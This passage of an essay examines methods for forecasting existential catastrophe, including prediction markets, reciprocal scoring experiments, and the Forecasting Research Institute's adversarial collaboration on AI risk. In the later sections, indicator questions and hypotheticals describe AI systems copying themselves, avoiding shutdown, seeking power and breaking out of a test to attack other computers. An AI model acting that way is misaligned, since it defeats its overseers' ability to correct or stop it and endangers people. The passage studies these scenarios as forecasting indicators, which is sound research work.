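Metaculus also has a series of questions, called Ragnarök, on whether a global catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, what might cause it, and whether it would kill nearly everyone. These questions are better than one about extinction, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to settle the forecast. But the answers are unstable. At one point, the community's median forecasts together implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, while the Metaculus Prediction, which combined the same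 users' forecasts differently, implied 3.66%. At another point, the series implied about a 3.5% chance of such a collapse, while the extinction question stood at 0.5%. Those two figures are compatible if about one such collapse in seven would kill everybody.

Some question writers promise to cancel a market if the people it depends on die. Eliezer Yudkowsky was supposed to settle one Manifold market in 2030. Its creator said he would cancel it if Yudkowsky died, and expected that it would never resolve if everyone died. He thought this distorted the price very little because most traders don't expect the world to end by 2030.

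The distortion can be large for a trader who gives extinction a substantial chance. Suppose a trader thinks humanity has a 20% chance of dying out before the deadline, and that a new law has a 60% chance of passing by then if humanity survives. The overall chance that humanity survives and the law passes in time is 48%, but the trader should be willing to pay up to 60% of the payout, because extinction would cancel the bet or leave nobody to lose it. The price therefore reflects only the law's chance of passing if humanity survives. If a market on extinction itself cancelled bets when extinction occurred, traders would have nothing to forecast, because survival would be the only outcome that could settle a bet.

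A chain of shorter markets might help if the only problem is a distant date. Scott Alexander's 2021 post *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses a reader's proposal for questions such as whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the real answer, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present, so no trader would have to wait more than five years. The chain doesn't work for extinction, because traders in 2095 would have no reason to buy "yes". Traders in 2090 should therefore predict a price near zero, and so should everyone before them.

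### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with excellent records and divides them into separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team and wins a larger prize for a closer prediction. The organiser can pay out within days, even if the question is about 2100.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could do no work and all say zero, do a quick search and all say 100 million, or do serious research and all say 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if the others know that at least one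 of the three always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer, they can win the prize only by all giving the researched number.

The paper also gives a mathematical version. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true answer is t and expects the others' average forecast to be m. She loses something for missing the truth, with weight α, and something for missing the average, with weight π, and both losses grow with the square of the error. Her best forecast is

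f = (αt + πm)/(α + π)

In the model, each person gets an independent, unbiased clue to the answer. Her best guess about the others is then the same as her best guess about the answer, so t equals m and she reports what she believes.

The proof fails if the forecaster thinks the others share a mistake. If she believes the risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 4.6%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for elections and oil prices, where the forecasters have seen one another's results, but they have no such results for extinction.

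#### The two studies

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about subjects such as COVID vaccinations, the weather and the stock market. The answers would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group competed for prizes for the best Brier scores, and another for prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where a more negative number is better.

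| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters' best guesses were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under Brier scoring, and both groups clearly beat the control group. On the second measure, which also covers how high and how low people thought each answer might be, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). That measure is arguably more relevant to forecasting extinction, because the possibilities of interest are at the extremes.

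The experiment also tied its predictions to real outcomes. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the people trying to predict their forecasts knew those forecasts would soon be checked. A tournament about extinction by 2100 would lack this check, because each group would only be predicting the other's forecasts.

The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating American COVID deaths, first as things stood and then under 13 hypothetical policies. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies similarly by expected lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both expected the most lives to be saved by a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Their combined forecast was that it would save more than 40,000 lives.

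The teams' agreement did not make their forecasts accurate. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, but later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the hypothetical order the forecasters assessed was considerably stricter than many of the real American ones. Alexander, who was excited by the method, said he wouldn't be too impressed even if the forecasters had matched the best scientific paper on the subject, because they could have found the paper and copied it. Two teams could also agree because they had copied the same paper.

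Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That is a small distortion in a forecast of a death toll, but nobody has measured the distortion in forecasts of extinction, where honest estimates can differ a hundredfold.

#### What agreement is worth

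The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which meant scoring participants on how well they predicted each other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is at most slight evidence for lower estimates. Good judges of evidence may see less danger, but people often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, so those with typical views would predict the group well even if the group was wrong. Superforecasters may also know better how other forecasters think.

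Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method works only if studying the evidence harder brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say, and that AI risk meets neither condition. There is now an easier way, because anyone can look up the medians from the 2022 tournament. A participant in a second tournament could start from the published 3% or 0.38%, adjust it slightly for recent news, and expect to score well. If the estimates then moved closer together, readers might mistake this for growing knowledge.

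The method can also penalize a forecaster for knowing something the others don't. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the prize depends on the other team's median, so one person's discovery brings no reward until that person has persuaded many of the others. Someone with a new and difficult argument about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, would earn more by giving the conventional number.

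In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend treating reciprocal scores warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. They suggest pairing each distant question with a reciprocal one, and trusting the scores only where they prove useful in other ways, such as by predicting events that people can check. Reciprocal scoring gives participants a reason to put in effort, which an unscored survey does not, but it can't show that their shared answer is right.

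### Early indicators

Forecasters can also look for indicators, which are events that would change their minds and will be settled much sooner. For each indicator, they give three probabilities: that it will occur, that catastrophe will follow if it does, and that catastrophe will follow if it doesn't. Unlike a policy adviser, they need to know only whether the indicator predicts catastrophe, not whether it is a cause.

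Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each with an indicator that has a 20% chance of occurring. The averaging rule for coherent credences holds in both.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| If the indicator occurs | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected size of the change | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |

The expected size of the change is the sum of each possible change multiplied by its probability. For the worried forecaster, it is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. An event that would completely change someone's mind is a poor indicator if it almost certainly won't happen.

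Rosenberg and colleagues express an indicator's value as a share of what a forecaster would gain from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would occur. This lets them compare people who start from very different probabilities. They describe indicators like these as 5–10% as informative as the oracle. The logarithmic score gives results in the same range. Learning the indicator's outcome would give the worried forecaster about 5% of the improvement in expected score that the oracle would, and the sceptic about 9%.

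An indicator can be informative for two people without bringing them closer together. Suppose Ann puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Ann gives an indicator a 50% chance of occurring, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it occurred and lower it to 10% if it didn't. Ben gives it a 10% chance, and would raise his estimate to 5.5% if it occurred and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would grow to 24.5 points if the indicator occurred and shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. Ann therefore expects an average gap of 17 points and Ben expects 11, and each expects the narrowing to come from a change in the other's estimate.

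If they had agreed on how likely the indicator was, they could not have expected it to narrow the gap between their forecasts. A coherent person expects new evidence to leave their probability unchanged on average, so two people who agree on how likely the evidence is should expect the average difference between them to stay the same. This limits how much indicators of AI risk can be expected to reduce disagreement, because the most and least worried people in the 2022 tournament mostly agreed about the near future.

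### What the worried and the sceptical expected to learn

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for better indicators in a smaller follow-up to its 2022 tournament, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in AI or its risks, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

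The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

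The best question for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. The worried participants said they would be less worried if years of progress produced no such finding. But for the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

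Progress on most other AI abilities and near-term economic effects were even weaker indicators. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. They differed mainly over what would happen afterwards. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

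The two groups' forecasts were close, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement, by a factor of more than 150, is therefore about dates and definitions. But if the sceptics are right about the dates, nobody alive today will see the question settled.

Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the stalemate. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who points out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another accepted this but replied that if a complicated argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Both points are fair, but neither helps much in choosing a probability. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the research as *Belief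 updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a different way of finding indicators. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

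They were still not very informative. The best question, about an event in which AI kills large numbers of people and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the value of an oracle. The best question due by 2030 scored 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems will deprive many people in some country of basic freedoms, for example by preventing at least 5% of its voters from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular platform questions scored 0.28%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that eight raters are very few, and that the raters made difficult judgements about tiny probabilities very quickly.

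It is unclear whether any of the main indicators has been met since, partly because their wording leaves so much to judgment. An AI agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers would have shown some of the abilities on METR's list, but perhaps not all of them. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether the AI only had to restart its own copies when someone switched one off, or had to break into secure computing centres and run there, which he thought would take a team of human engineers. Another indicator, due by 2050, requires a developer to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power, and an outsider would have difficulty checking that figure.

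Most of the indicators in the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues' own questions begin to resolve that year, and they suggest checking then whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would. A sceptic who said they would go from 1% to 3.37% but stays at 1% will need to explain why, even though no one will know which number was right.
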